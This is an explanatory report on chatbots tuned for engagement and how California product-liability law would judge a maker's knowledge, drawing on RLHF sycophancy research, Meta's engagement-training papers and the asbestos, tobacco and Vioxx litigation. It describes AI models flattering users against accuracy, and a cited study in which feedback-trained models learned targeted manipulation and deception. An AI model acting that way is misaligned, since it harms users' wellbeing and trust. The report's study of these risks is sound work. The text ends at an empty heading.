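# Chatbots Optimized for Engagement: When the Law Treats Them as Exploiting Their Users

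## How chatbots are tuned for engagement, and what the law means by knowledge

Engagement optimization means choosing or training a product to increase measures of use, such as how often people return, how long they stay or how many messages they send. Social media companies have long done this, and companies that make chatbots (programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language) now do it too. The practice carries a particular risk with chatbots because they compose answers for each user, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Optimizing for liking or use can therefore reward sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good.

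Families of users who died or fell seriously ill have sued chatbot makers, mostly in California, and government agencies have also brought cases. Many of these disputes depend on what the company knew. The law treats a company that sold a product with an unforeseeable danger differently from one whose managers saw the danger in their own test results and went ahead. Courts recognize several states of mind between those two, with different consequences. Deciding where a chatbot maker falls in this range requires some understanding of how a chatbot comes to talk the way it does.

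### From ratings to a chatbot's manner

A chatbot begins as a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, describes the training that follows. Engineers first tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

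For qualities that no program can check, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and pick one. Engineers then fit a score r to each answer so that the scores reproduce the choices, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters tend to prefer answers that share the user's opinion, r includes that preference along with their others. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) documented sycophancy in five AI assistants and found that human preferences, and the preference models trained on them, contributed to it.

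*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can amplify raters' slight preference for agreement. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described. In the paper's idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose that raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55 times in 100, which is a score gap of about 0.2, and that before training the model goes along with a user's mistake in 20 percent of its answers. If all the answers of each type score alike, that share rises to about 41 percent at β = 5 and 65 percent at β = 10. This can happen even if no engineer wants the model to flatter users. Training has little to amplify where the model is already nearly certain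 of the right answer.

Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Whether preference training increases sycophancy therefore depends on the reward model, and a company can measure how often its reward model favors agreeing answers before it releases a chatbot.

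They also conjecture, but did not test, that the lean should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to reward an answer that agrees with it. This matters for consumer products, where a thumbs-up button in the chat window lets users rate the answers to their own prompts.

### Training on reactions, choosing by A/B test

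Meta has published two unusually detailed accounts of training chatbots on what users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users do this for only about 0.1 percent of messages. The team chose the heart partly because it was linked to retention. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then weighted its score at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

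An A/B test compared the three versions by giving each to a randomly chosen group of users and measuring what they did. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the moderate weight and 28 percent with the high one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent respectively. Safety scores also fell. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores because users rarely send hearts after a refusal. Han and colleagues present these results as a trade-off to manage by choosing the weights carefully, which is a reasonable engineering view. Their paper also documents what one team at one company had learned by the time it was written.

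*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Meta optimized for engagement. These models power the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training cannot adjust a model toward engagement directly, because no formula connects the words in a reply to whether the user returns later. The team therefore used reward models as stand-ins, built mainly from annotators' rankings of which reply was more engaging. It repeated a cycle of collecting conversations, training the reward models, updating the chatbot and testing it on the public. Each test ran for seven days, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each group, and measured breadth (roughly the share of days on which a user engaged at all) and depth (the average amount of use among those who did). Seven of the eight versions released after launch beat their baseline,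 by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

The team also tried user signals, including whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. That signal does not distinguish a delighted user from a distressed one who cannot stop. The team judged such signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, in part because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They cited ChatGPT's sycophancy problem as the precedent. They still used two of the signals to rank candidate replies for the training data. If harm followed, a jury would have to answer questions such as whether limiting the signals to this use was a sensible precaution.

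The main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list cover length, emoji, refusals, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy or dependence on the chatbot. Positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent of replies. Safety classifiers and adversarial testing ran separately. A seven-day test would also miss a harm that builds up over months. OpenAI similarly compares versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

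### Memory, personas and follow-up questions

Some features, such as memory, affect engagement without further training. Memory lets a chatbot carry facts about the user between conversations, which makes it more useful but also gives it opinions to echo. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems across five models and found more sycophancy with memory than with the plain chat history. Much of it arose when the system extracted facts to store. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally linked stored user profiles to more agreement, but found no such increase in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles. User context also did not raise sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT 5.1. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad increase.

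A persona is a character with a name, traits and instructions that the chatbot maintains. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that adopting a persona changes a model's behavior across many tasks. In the Meta project, the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. This helps users who want a consistent character, but it also makes a character more reliably agreeable if a user has written it never to disagree.

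The effect of training depends heavily on the exact signal used. A question at the end of a reply invites another message, so a designer who wants longer sessions has reason to add one. Yet the heart-trained models of Han and colleagues asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The team had chosen hearts as a sign of retention, but users often leave one when they say goodbye, and the models learned to say goodbye more often. In the most heavily trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. A company could cite an unexpected result like this to argue that it did not foresee a specific behavior. It would be harder to claim ignorance of the general point that training on approval distorts behavior, because researchers had already published it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained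 models on simulated user feedback, found harmful behavior aimed at particular users, and presented the result as evidence against the practice. By August 2026, *Position* (2026) had described sycophancy as a predictable failure wherever raters reward affirmation.

### The ladder of mental states

How much it matters in law what a company could have predicted depends on the claim. The three suits against OpenAI that Ayanian discusses in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* are all before California courts, so California is the main example here. Ayanian also points out that strict liability claims face a threshold problem, because strict liability applies to products and courts have usually treated software as a service. Negligence claims do not depend on whether software is a product.

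The table lists states of mind from least to most blameworthy. Unless otherwise noted, the standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, that a fact is more likely true than not.

| State of mind | Meaning | Role in California law | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No fault needed; the maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful | Design defect | The user proves that the design caused harm, and either that it was less safe than consumers expect or, under a second test, nothing more: the company must then prove that benefits outweigh risks |
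| Constructive knowledge | The company did not know, but a reasonable company in its position would have | Negligence; failure to warn, where strict liability applies an expert's standard | The user proves that the risk was knowable; the company may answer with evidence of the state of science |
| Actual knowledge | People in the company really knew | Enough for the knowledge element of a warning claim; required for fraud by concealment | The user proves it, usually from internal documents and testimony |
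| Willfulness | The company acted, or kept silent, deliberately and not by oversight | One part of malice; not enough alone for punitive damages | The user proves a deliberate choice, by clear and convincing evidence if punitive damages are at stake |
| Conscious disregard | The company knew of a probable serious harm and went ahead without acting on it | Malice or oppression, if the conduct was also despicable | The user proves it by clear and convincing evidence, and traces it to an officer, director or managing agent |
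| Intent to harm | The company meant to cause injury | Malice | The same proof as for conscious disregard |

Nothing in the published accounts of chatbot training suggests intent to harm. The realistic disputes concern the steps below it.

### Design defect: weighing risk against usefulness

In a design defect claim, the user argues that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous, whatever warnings came with it. California has two tests for this, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). One is the consumer expectations test, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction. The user must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used or misused in a way the maker intended or could reasonably foresee. The company's knowledge is not part of this test.

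The alternative is to weigh risk against benefit. Once the user has shown that the design caused the injury, the burden of proof shifts to the company, under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction No. 1204. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what the product and its users would have lost. For a chatbot, the benefits might include a friendly tone and a memory that spares people from repeating themselves. To argue that a safer design was feasible, a plaintiff could point to the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, which subtracts points from answers that endorse a false belief and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. They proved that it is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. A company would respond that they did not test it on a deployed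 product and that it depends on a reliable detector of agreement.

Plaintiffs can plead both tests together. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in Los Angeles in November 2025, the parents of a 23-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT failed to meet consumer expectations and that its risks outweighed its benefits. The safer alternatives they name include ending conversations about self-harm and escalating more effectively in a crisis, according to the summary of the complaint in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

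### Failure to warn: risks known or knowable

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that a maker did not tell users of a danger it knew of or should have known of. The leading authority is the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, sued asbestos manufacturers over his lung disease. The manufacturers wanted to show that nobody at the time could have known of the danger at the concentrations their products gave off. Anderson replied that their knowledge was irrelevant under strict liability. The court allowed the evidence, reasoning that no one can warn of an unknowable danger and that the opposite rule would make every maker an insurer of its customers.

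Strict liability remained harsher on manufacturers than negligence after the decision. In negligence, the user must prove that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it. In strict liability, the user need prove only that the company did not adequately warn of a risk "known or knowable" in light of the best prevailing science. The court gave the example of a manufacturer that reasonably decides not to warn because its own tests contradict the scientific community. That manufacturer might escape a negligence claim but would still be strictly liable. Justice Mosk, writing separately, thought the distinction often made no substantial difference in practice, because both claims depend on actual or constructive knowledge.

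The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) turns the rule into seven elements that the user must prove:

1. The defendant made, distributed or sold the product.
2. The product had risks that were known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, at the time.
3. Those risks presented a substantial danger in intended or reasonably foreseeable use or misuse.
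4. Ordinary consumers would not have recognized them.
5. The defendant failed to warn adequately.
6. The user suffered harm.
7. The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in causing it.

Causation is also an element of the negligence version, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence*. It is a real obstacle in either claim, because a company is not liable if the same injury would have happened with a proper warning on the screen.

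Research on sycophancy bears on the second element. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), a prescription drug case, the California Supreme Court held makers to the knowledge of an expert in the field, who keeps up with scientific discoveries, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research. Actual knowledge also satisfies the element, as when a company's private A/B tests reveal a danger before outside scientists find it. But a maker need not warn of obvious dangers, and a drug maker need not warn of merely speculative ones. A finding that only a minority of scientists support may not count as generally accepted.

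Much then depends on how a court describes the risk. The *Shamblin* complaint alleges that psychological dependency was a known or knowable danger when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. By then researchers had published good evidence that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, but that falls short of accepted knowledge that a chatbot can draw a user into dependency or delusion. A plaintiff will therefore want the risk described broadly, and a defendant will want it described narrowly. Timing matters too, because each update changes the chatbot and is arguably a new distribution, which a court would judge by the science at that date. A warning that nobody could have written in 2024 may be required by 2026.

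### Malice, oppression or fraud

Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter, require much more. California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows them only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the jury must find the fact highly probable. Malice is either intent to injure or "despicable conduct" carried on with willful and conscious disregard of others' rights or safety. Oppression is despicable conduct that puts someone through cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud includes deliberately concealing a material fact that the defendant knew, in order to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise cause injury.

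Constructive knowledge does not meet any of these definitions, so a company that should have known but did not may owe full compensation and no punitive damages. For a corporation to owe punitive damages, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or ratified the wrong, or knowingly employed an unfit person with conscious disregard of others' safety. An engineer's worried message about a test result therefore proves that someone in the company knew, but it does not prove malice without evidence that someone with real authority read it and went ahead.

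### Honest error and exploitation

Under these rules, honest error can be defined as harm from a risk that was neither known nor knowable when the company released the version in question, or from a risk that the company knew about and handled reasonably. Handling a risk reasonably means doing what a careful company with the same information would have done, whether that meant testing further, changing the design, warning users or accepting a small remaining danger.

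A company that makes an honest mistake can still be liable. If the maker could not have known of a risk, a failure-to-warn claim fails in both negligence and strict liability. But as Justice Broussard stressed in his concurrence in *Anderson*, a user who relies on consumer expectations alone can recover whether or not the maker could have known. Handling a risk reasonably defeats a negligence claim and makes malice very hard to prove, but a maker that reasonably chose not to warn can still be strictly liable for that choice.

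This report uses "exploitation" to mean profiting from a vulnerability that the company knows of or should know of. Exploitation is not itself a cause of action, so a plaintiff has to plead design defect, failure to warn, negligence, fraud or an unfair practice. The federal test for an unfair practice depends more on consumers' injury than on the company's state of mind. Because the definition of exploitation includes what a company should know, a company can meet it without any executive wishing a user harm.

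The Meta experiment with hearts illustrates what the definition requires. Meta stood to gain from retention, and hearts rose most in conversations about relationships and companionship, where some users were probably lonely. But Han and colleagues report no harm to those users, and the extra hearts could mean only that people seeking company enjoyed the conversation. Calling it exploitation would require evidence that the cheerful version took advantage of a weakness and that Meta had reason to know it.

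## Asbestos, tobacco and Vioxx: how companies' own research became evidence

A company's own files often prove what it had reason to know, and American courts have examined such files for decades. The litigation over asbestos, cigarettes and the painkiller Vioxx shows that research can affect a company's blame in different ways. According to the trial record in a leading asbestos case, the manufacturers had never tested how their product affected the workers who used it. Cigarette companies had studied their products closely and concealed much of what they learned. Merck, which made Vioxx, disclosed the clinical trial result that later counted against it, along with an explanation that regulators doubted.

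### Asbestos and the duty to test

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when a biopsy showed asbestosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling asbestos fibers. He also had mesothelioma, a cancer with the same cause. He testified that he had known for years that the dust was bad for him, but that he and his coworkers thought it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers for failing to warn him and died before the trial. A jury held the six companies still in the case strictly liable. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law and upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

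The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. They relied on a 1945 survey of shipyard workers that found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear, and 95 percent of the men in the survey had worked in the trade for less than ten years. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in more than 90 percent of those with over forty years' exposure. Meta's seven-day chatbot tests were also too short to detect harm that develops slowly.

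Judge John Minor Wisdom, who wrote the opinion, accepted that a seller must warn only of dangers it can reasonably foresee, but he held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of the science, which was a major factor in the outcome. One expert witness testified to "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos before 1935, and the manufacturers' own expert agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s.

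Wisdom considered a manufacturer's "duty to test and inspect his product" even more important. The amount of research must match the danger, and a manufacturer may not simply wait for others to report it. This duty closes a gap in the expert standard. If companies were responsible only for knowing the published science, the maker of a new product could stay ignorant by not studying it, since outsiders would rarely have studied it either. Under *Borel*, a company is also responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed. The lack of research became evidence against the asbestos companies, none of which had tested the effect on insulation workers or checked whether the dust exceeded the limits that industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

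The usefulness of asbestos insulation also did not excuse a manufacturer from warning workers of its dangers. The Fifth Circuit drew on an earlier polio vaccine case, which required a warning even though the risk of contracting polio was one in a million. The insulation might well be worth the risk, but the worker had a right to decide that for himself.

The jury found four of the six companies negligent but none grossly negligent, and set total damages at $79,436. Juries don't explain their verdicts, but it is hard to infer conscious disregard from a record that consists mainly of things a company failed to do. *Borel* does not bind California courts, although California also holds manufacturers to an expert's standard. The reasoning in *Borel* would be a problem for a chatbot company that tracked positive sentiment in every release but never measured dependence.

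### What the cigarette companies knew

On January 4, 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to disease, all the leading American cigarette manufacturers except Liggett published an advertisement in newspapers across the country called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers." They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and that people's health came before every other consideration in their business. They also promised to fund research through a new joint committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity."

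In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) compare this promise with the companies' internal papers. They had represented Minnesota in its suit against the industry, so they selected the papers as advocates. The companies complained of cherry-picking, but a special master, whom the court appointed to review the documents, found that the companies had neither disputed the contents nor produced papers of their own to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

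The tobacco companies' internal papers on smoking and cancer begin before the advertisement. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the literature and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, visited American tobacco executives and researchers. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds scientist called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant."

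Early juries did not see the companies' internal research. Reynolds and other companies won a 1960 trial over a smoker's claim, and the judge was satisfied that the jury had not accepted that smoking caused the cancer. The Fifth Circuit affirmed in 1963, ten years before *Borel*, saying that a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable." By then the industry's own scientists had largely accepted the link between smoking and cancer that its lawyers were disputing in court.

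The research on nicotine was at least as damaging. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." A Philip Morris scientist suggested in 1972 thinking of the cigarette as a "dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine." In 1973 Reynolds investigated why Philip Morris's Marlboro brand was selling so well, and its chemists pointed to the acidity of the smoke. At a pH of about 6 or below, nearly all the nicotine is bound to acids and smokers absorb it slowly. At a higher pH, more of it is free and smokers absorb it fast enough to feel a "kick." Ammonia compounds raise the pH, and Philip Morris had begun using them in the mid-1960s. By 1989, according to a Brown & Williamson document, every American manufacturer except Liggett used ammonia technology in some products.

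The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, said in 1988 that claims of addiction "contradict common sense," although the companies' internal papers named the mechanism. This part of the history is the most relevant to engagement optimization because the companies were studying and adjusting a design feature that affected how strongly customers wanted more.

### Research under the lawyers' control

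Some people in the tobacco industry recognized early that research could affect liability. In 1964 Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, warned that failing to study smoking and disease "could give rise to negligence charges." In 1970 David Hardy, a lawyer who had long advised the industry, described the opposite risk to Brown & Williamson. He wrote that evidence that a company actually knew smoking was dangerous would go far toward proving a claim for compensation, and could also show the "willfulness or recklessness" that supports punitive damages. A company that ran studies to avoid a negligence charge might therefore create proof of actual knowledge.

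The industry responded partly by doing less research in-house. In 1967 Reynolds had opened a laboratory, known as the "mouse house," where scientists exposed animals to smoke, and early results showed emphysema. Reynolds closed it in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists, citing business reasons. According to a British American Tobacco memorandum from the period, however, the American companies had a tacit agreement not to do biological research in-house, and the president of Philip Morris had complained to his counterpart at Reynolds. Philip Morris itself had important studies done in Cologne, Germany.

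Lawyers also took charge of research that did go ahead. The companies tried to extend attorney-client privilege, the right to keep confidential legal advice out of evidence, to science. According to one Liggett document, if the scientific director of the Council for Tobacco Research disliked a proposed project, it became a "lawyers' special project." The companies then claimed the results were privileged. Reynolds made the same claim for more than 2,500 reports by its scientist Frank Colby. When Minnesota's lawyers asked him whether he had written his analyses for the whole company, he answered that they were "channeled through the lawyers mostly."

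The secrecy began to fail in 1994, when Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, released about 4,000 pages of the company's documents. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to them the following year. In August 1994 Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. The plaintiffs concentrated on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages in all earlier litigation, eventually produced more than four million. The industry as a whole turned over about 35 million, but withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged.

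Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ruled that a company could not advertise favorable health research and claim privilege for the rest. He held that a manufacturer has its own obligation to investigate the safety of its product and to warn users of what it finds. Scientific work done to meet that obligation does not become legal advice just because a lawyer commissioned it or received a copy.

He also applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or a fraud. At this stage Minnesota needed only a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would support a finding of fraud if nobody rebutted it, and in May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that it had one. The companies then had several chances to respond before the special master, who read samples from each category of documents because the judge had estimated that one lawyer would need more than six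 years to read them all. The special master concluded that the lawyers' control of research fell within the exception and recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. A federal court in Kansas had already applied the exception to the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, citing inadequate testing and reliance on invalid studies, among other things. Courts now face a similar argument over Meta's internal research.

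The U.S. Supreme Court refused to halt the handover of the documents, and the companies settled on May 8, 1998, just before the case went to the jury. Minnesota would receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years, and Blue Cross $469 million over five. Because the case settled, the fraud findings remained preliminary rulings about access to documents, and a judgment on the merits came only eight years later.

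### The 2006 judgment

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which prohibits running an organization through repeated crimes. The crimes here were mail and wire fraud, so the government had to prove a scheme to deceive. That meant directly comparing what the companies knew with what they told the public, which a simple claim for a defective product would not have required.

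Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in August 2006. Her central finding on research, reproduced in *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009), was that over about fifty years, different companies at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research," destroyed documents, and intentionally made improper claims of privilege over many thousands more. She found that they did this to maintain their public positions on smoking and addiction, protect themselves in litigation, and avoid regulation. She also found that they "manipulated the use of nicotine so as to increase and perpetuate addiction," in a passage quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

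Kessler held the lawyers partly responsible. In a passage that appears in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she wrote that they had devised the policies for destroying documents and hidden the industry's ties to friendly expert witnesses. The court had also sanctioned Philip Morris in 2004 for destroying evidence, after eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" violated its orders, according to the Justice Department's history of the case. Under California's rule on punitive damages, the involvement of such senior people can matter as much as the conduct itself.

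Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. She did not hold Liggett liable. It had been the first of the manufacturers to acknowledge publicly that smoking causes disease. An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009 and sent four issues back to the trial court, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in June 2010. One of their objections was that nobody had identified an individual employee who said something he believed to be false. The objection did not protect them from liability, but any company could raise it if one team runs its experiments and another writes its public statements.

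### Vioxx: a clear difference with an unclear cause

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers block both COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining, and COX-2, an enzyme that contributes to pain and inflammation. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2 and so spare the stomach. An early study for the company raised a concern about the heart. Blocking COX-2 seemed to reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, which opposes clotting, but not of thromboxane, which promotes it. In theory, this would make clots more likely.

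The Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals' *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Carol A. Ernst* (2009) recounts what Merck did next, largely from the testimony of one of its research executives. Merck reported the theory to advisers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1998, and the agency considered it a theoretical concern unsupported by evidence. Merck also arranged for independent physicians to watch for clotting events in its trials. The 54 trials before approval in May 1999 showed no statistically significant difference in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and either a placebo or the older drugs.

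The first results of a larger trial, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), arrived in March 2000. About 4,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the approved dose for osteoarthritis, and another 4,000 took naproxen, an older painkiller. Over nine months the Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 of its members (0.5 percent) had clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with four (0.1 percent) in the naproxen group.

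If the two drugs had carried equal risk, 24 events would split that unevenly by chance only about once in 650 trials. But nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused clots, naproxen prevented them, or both. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen. To account for all of it, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five events, a large effect for a painkiller.

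Merck had some support for its reading. In two trials with Alzheimer's patients, people who took Vioxx had fewer clotting events than people who took a placebo. But those trials used 25 milligrams and a different kind of patient, so they could not rule out a danger at the higher dose or in people with arthritis. A stock analyst looked at the arthritis studies on their own, found more cardiovascular events with Vioxx than with a placebo, and doubted the naproxen explanation. Merck's lead scientist forwarded the analysis to a colleague with a threat to "boil him in oil" if he raised it at a meeting.

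Merck announced both VIGOR findings that same month and sent doctors the full published report in 2001, but its marketing was less candid. The FDA wrote that a promotional campaign minimized the cardiovascular findings and that no adequate, well-controlled studies supported the claim that naproxen protects the heart. That claim was defensible as a hypothesis, but Merck used a training video to instruct sales representatives to answer "that is not true" if a doctor asked whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

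In September 2004 the safety board of a colon polyp trial told Merck that patients on Vioxx were having significantly more cardiovascular events than patients on a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug a week later.

### What the Vioxx juries and judges decided

Bob Ernst died suddenly in May 2001, about eight months after his doctor prescribed Vioxx for tendinitis. In 2005 a Texas jury found that the drug's design and marketing were defective and that Merck had acted negligently and with malice. It awarded his widow $24.45 million in compensation and $229 million in punitive damages. A state cap reduced the total judgment to $26.1 million.

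The Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals reversed the award, leaving her with nothing. It accepted that there was some evidence that Vioxx could cause clots in general, but she also had to show that a clot had killed her husband. The autopsy had found no clot and attributed his death to an irregular heartbeat caused by hardened arteries. Her experts suggested that a clot might have dissolved or been dislodged by attempts to revive him, but the judges called this speculation. The lack of proof that a clot killed him decided the appeal, so they did not rule on negligence or malice. The reversal therefore gives little indication of whether Merck had handled the VIGOR data responsibly.

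On the day of the first *Ernst* reversal in May 2008, a New Jersey appeals court upheld $4.5 million in compensation to the estate of a man named McDarby in another Vioxx case but rejected the consumer fraud finding, according to KFF Health News' *Appeals Courts Overturn Two Verdicts, Judgment on Award Payment in Vioxx Lawsuits*. *Merck Reports Texas Court Reverses Vioxx Injury Decision* (Krauskopf, 2008) reported that the court also reversed the punitive damages.

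In a third case, a Texas jury awarded $32 million to the family of Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old who died within a month of starting Vioxx. JURIST's *Texas appeals court overturns jury award against Merck in Vioxx case* (2008) reported that a cap reduced the award to $7.75 million before an appeals court overturned it. The case then went to the Texas Supreme Court, which held that plaintiffs who rely on population studies need two independent studies showing a doubled risk in circumstances substantially similar to their own, according to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use Of Epidemiological Evidence* (2011).

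In November 2007, before these appeals, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle thousands of claims. Such a settlement reflects the cost and uncertainty of further trials as well as the strength of the claims, so it does not show that a court would have found conscious disregard.

### Clarity, response and public statements

The three histories differ first in how clear the finding was. By 1958, cigarette company scientists broadly agreed on the cause of the harm. The danger of asbestos was equally clear, but from published studies that the manufacturers had not followed up with their own tests. Merck had clear numbers but no clear cause, which makes it hardest to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one.

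A company's actions while the cause of harm is uncertain can help settle the question. Merck continued placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx and withdrew the drug when one found evidence of harm. Reynolds, by contrast, closed its laboratory. The law faulted the asbestos manufacturers for having no findings to respond to.

Public statements were probably the main reason the cigarette companies fared worst. The asbestos companies had stayed silent, which was enough to make them liable for compensation. The cigarette companies told the public the opposite of what their own scientists believed, and a court found fraud. Merck's conduct fell between the two, since it disclosed the data but oversold its interpretation. One jury found malice, and the appeals left the question unsettled.

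An A/B test usually compares one version of a chatbot with another, just as VIGOR compared one drug with another. If users of the new version show more signs of dependence, the company learns that it is worse than the old one on that measure, but not whether either version is worse for people than no chatbot at all. To find out, the company needs a comparison group without the product or feature, like the placebo group in a drug trial.

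## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: a jury finds negligence and malice in product design

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* was the first American trial over a claim that social media companies had made their products addictive by design. Opening statements began in the Los Angeles Superior Court on February 9, 2026. The products were Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube. Neither is a chatbot, but jurors had to decide what the two companies knew, or should have known, about features that kept people using a product, and whether the companies' conduct amounted to malice. The main dispute was about causation in one person's life, as in the Texas Vioxx case, where Bob Ernst's widow lost her award because she could not prove that the drug had killed him in particular.

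### The plaintiff and the features she blamed

K.G.M., or Kaley, was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, who said she had started using YouTube at six. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) says she joined Instagram at 11, while The Washington Times (2026) reported testimony that she was nine. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13. She told the jury that she used to run to the school bathroom to check her posts' likes, and that she withdrew from friends and family. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance, as she compared herself with others and used beauty filters on her pictures.

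K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed the way the apps worked. Infinite scroll keeps loading new posts, so the feed has no natural end. Autoplay starts the next video without the viewer choosing it, and notifications prompt people to return to the app. Mark Lanier, her lead trial lawyer, compared the result to a casino.

Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. It was one of thousands in a coordinated proceeding before Judge Carolyn Kuhl. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, were also defendants but settled with K.G.M. before the trial. The remaining claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn.

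### How the judge separated design from content

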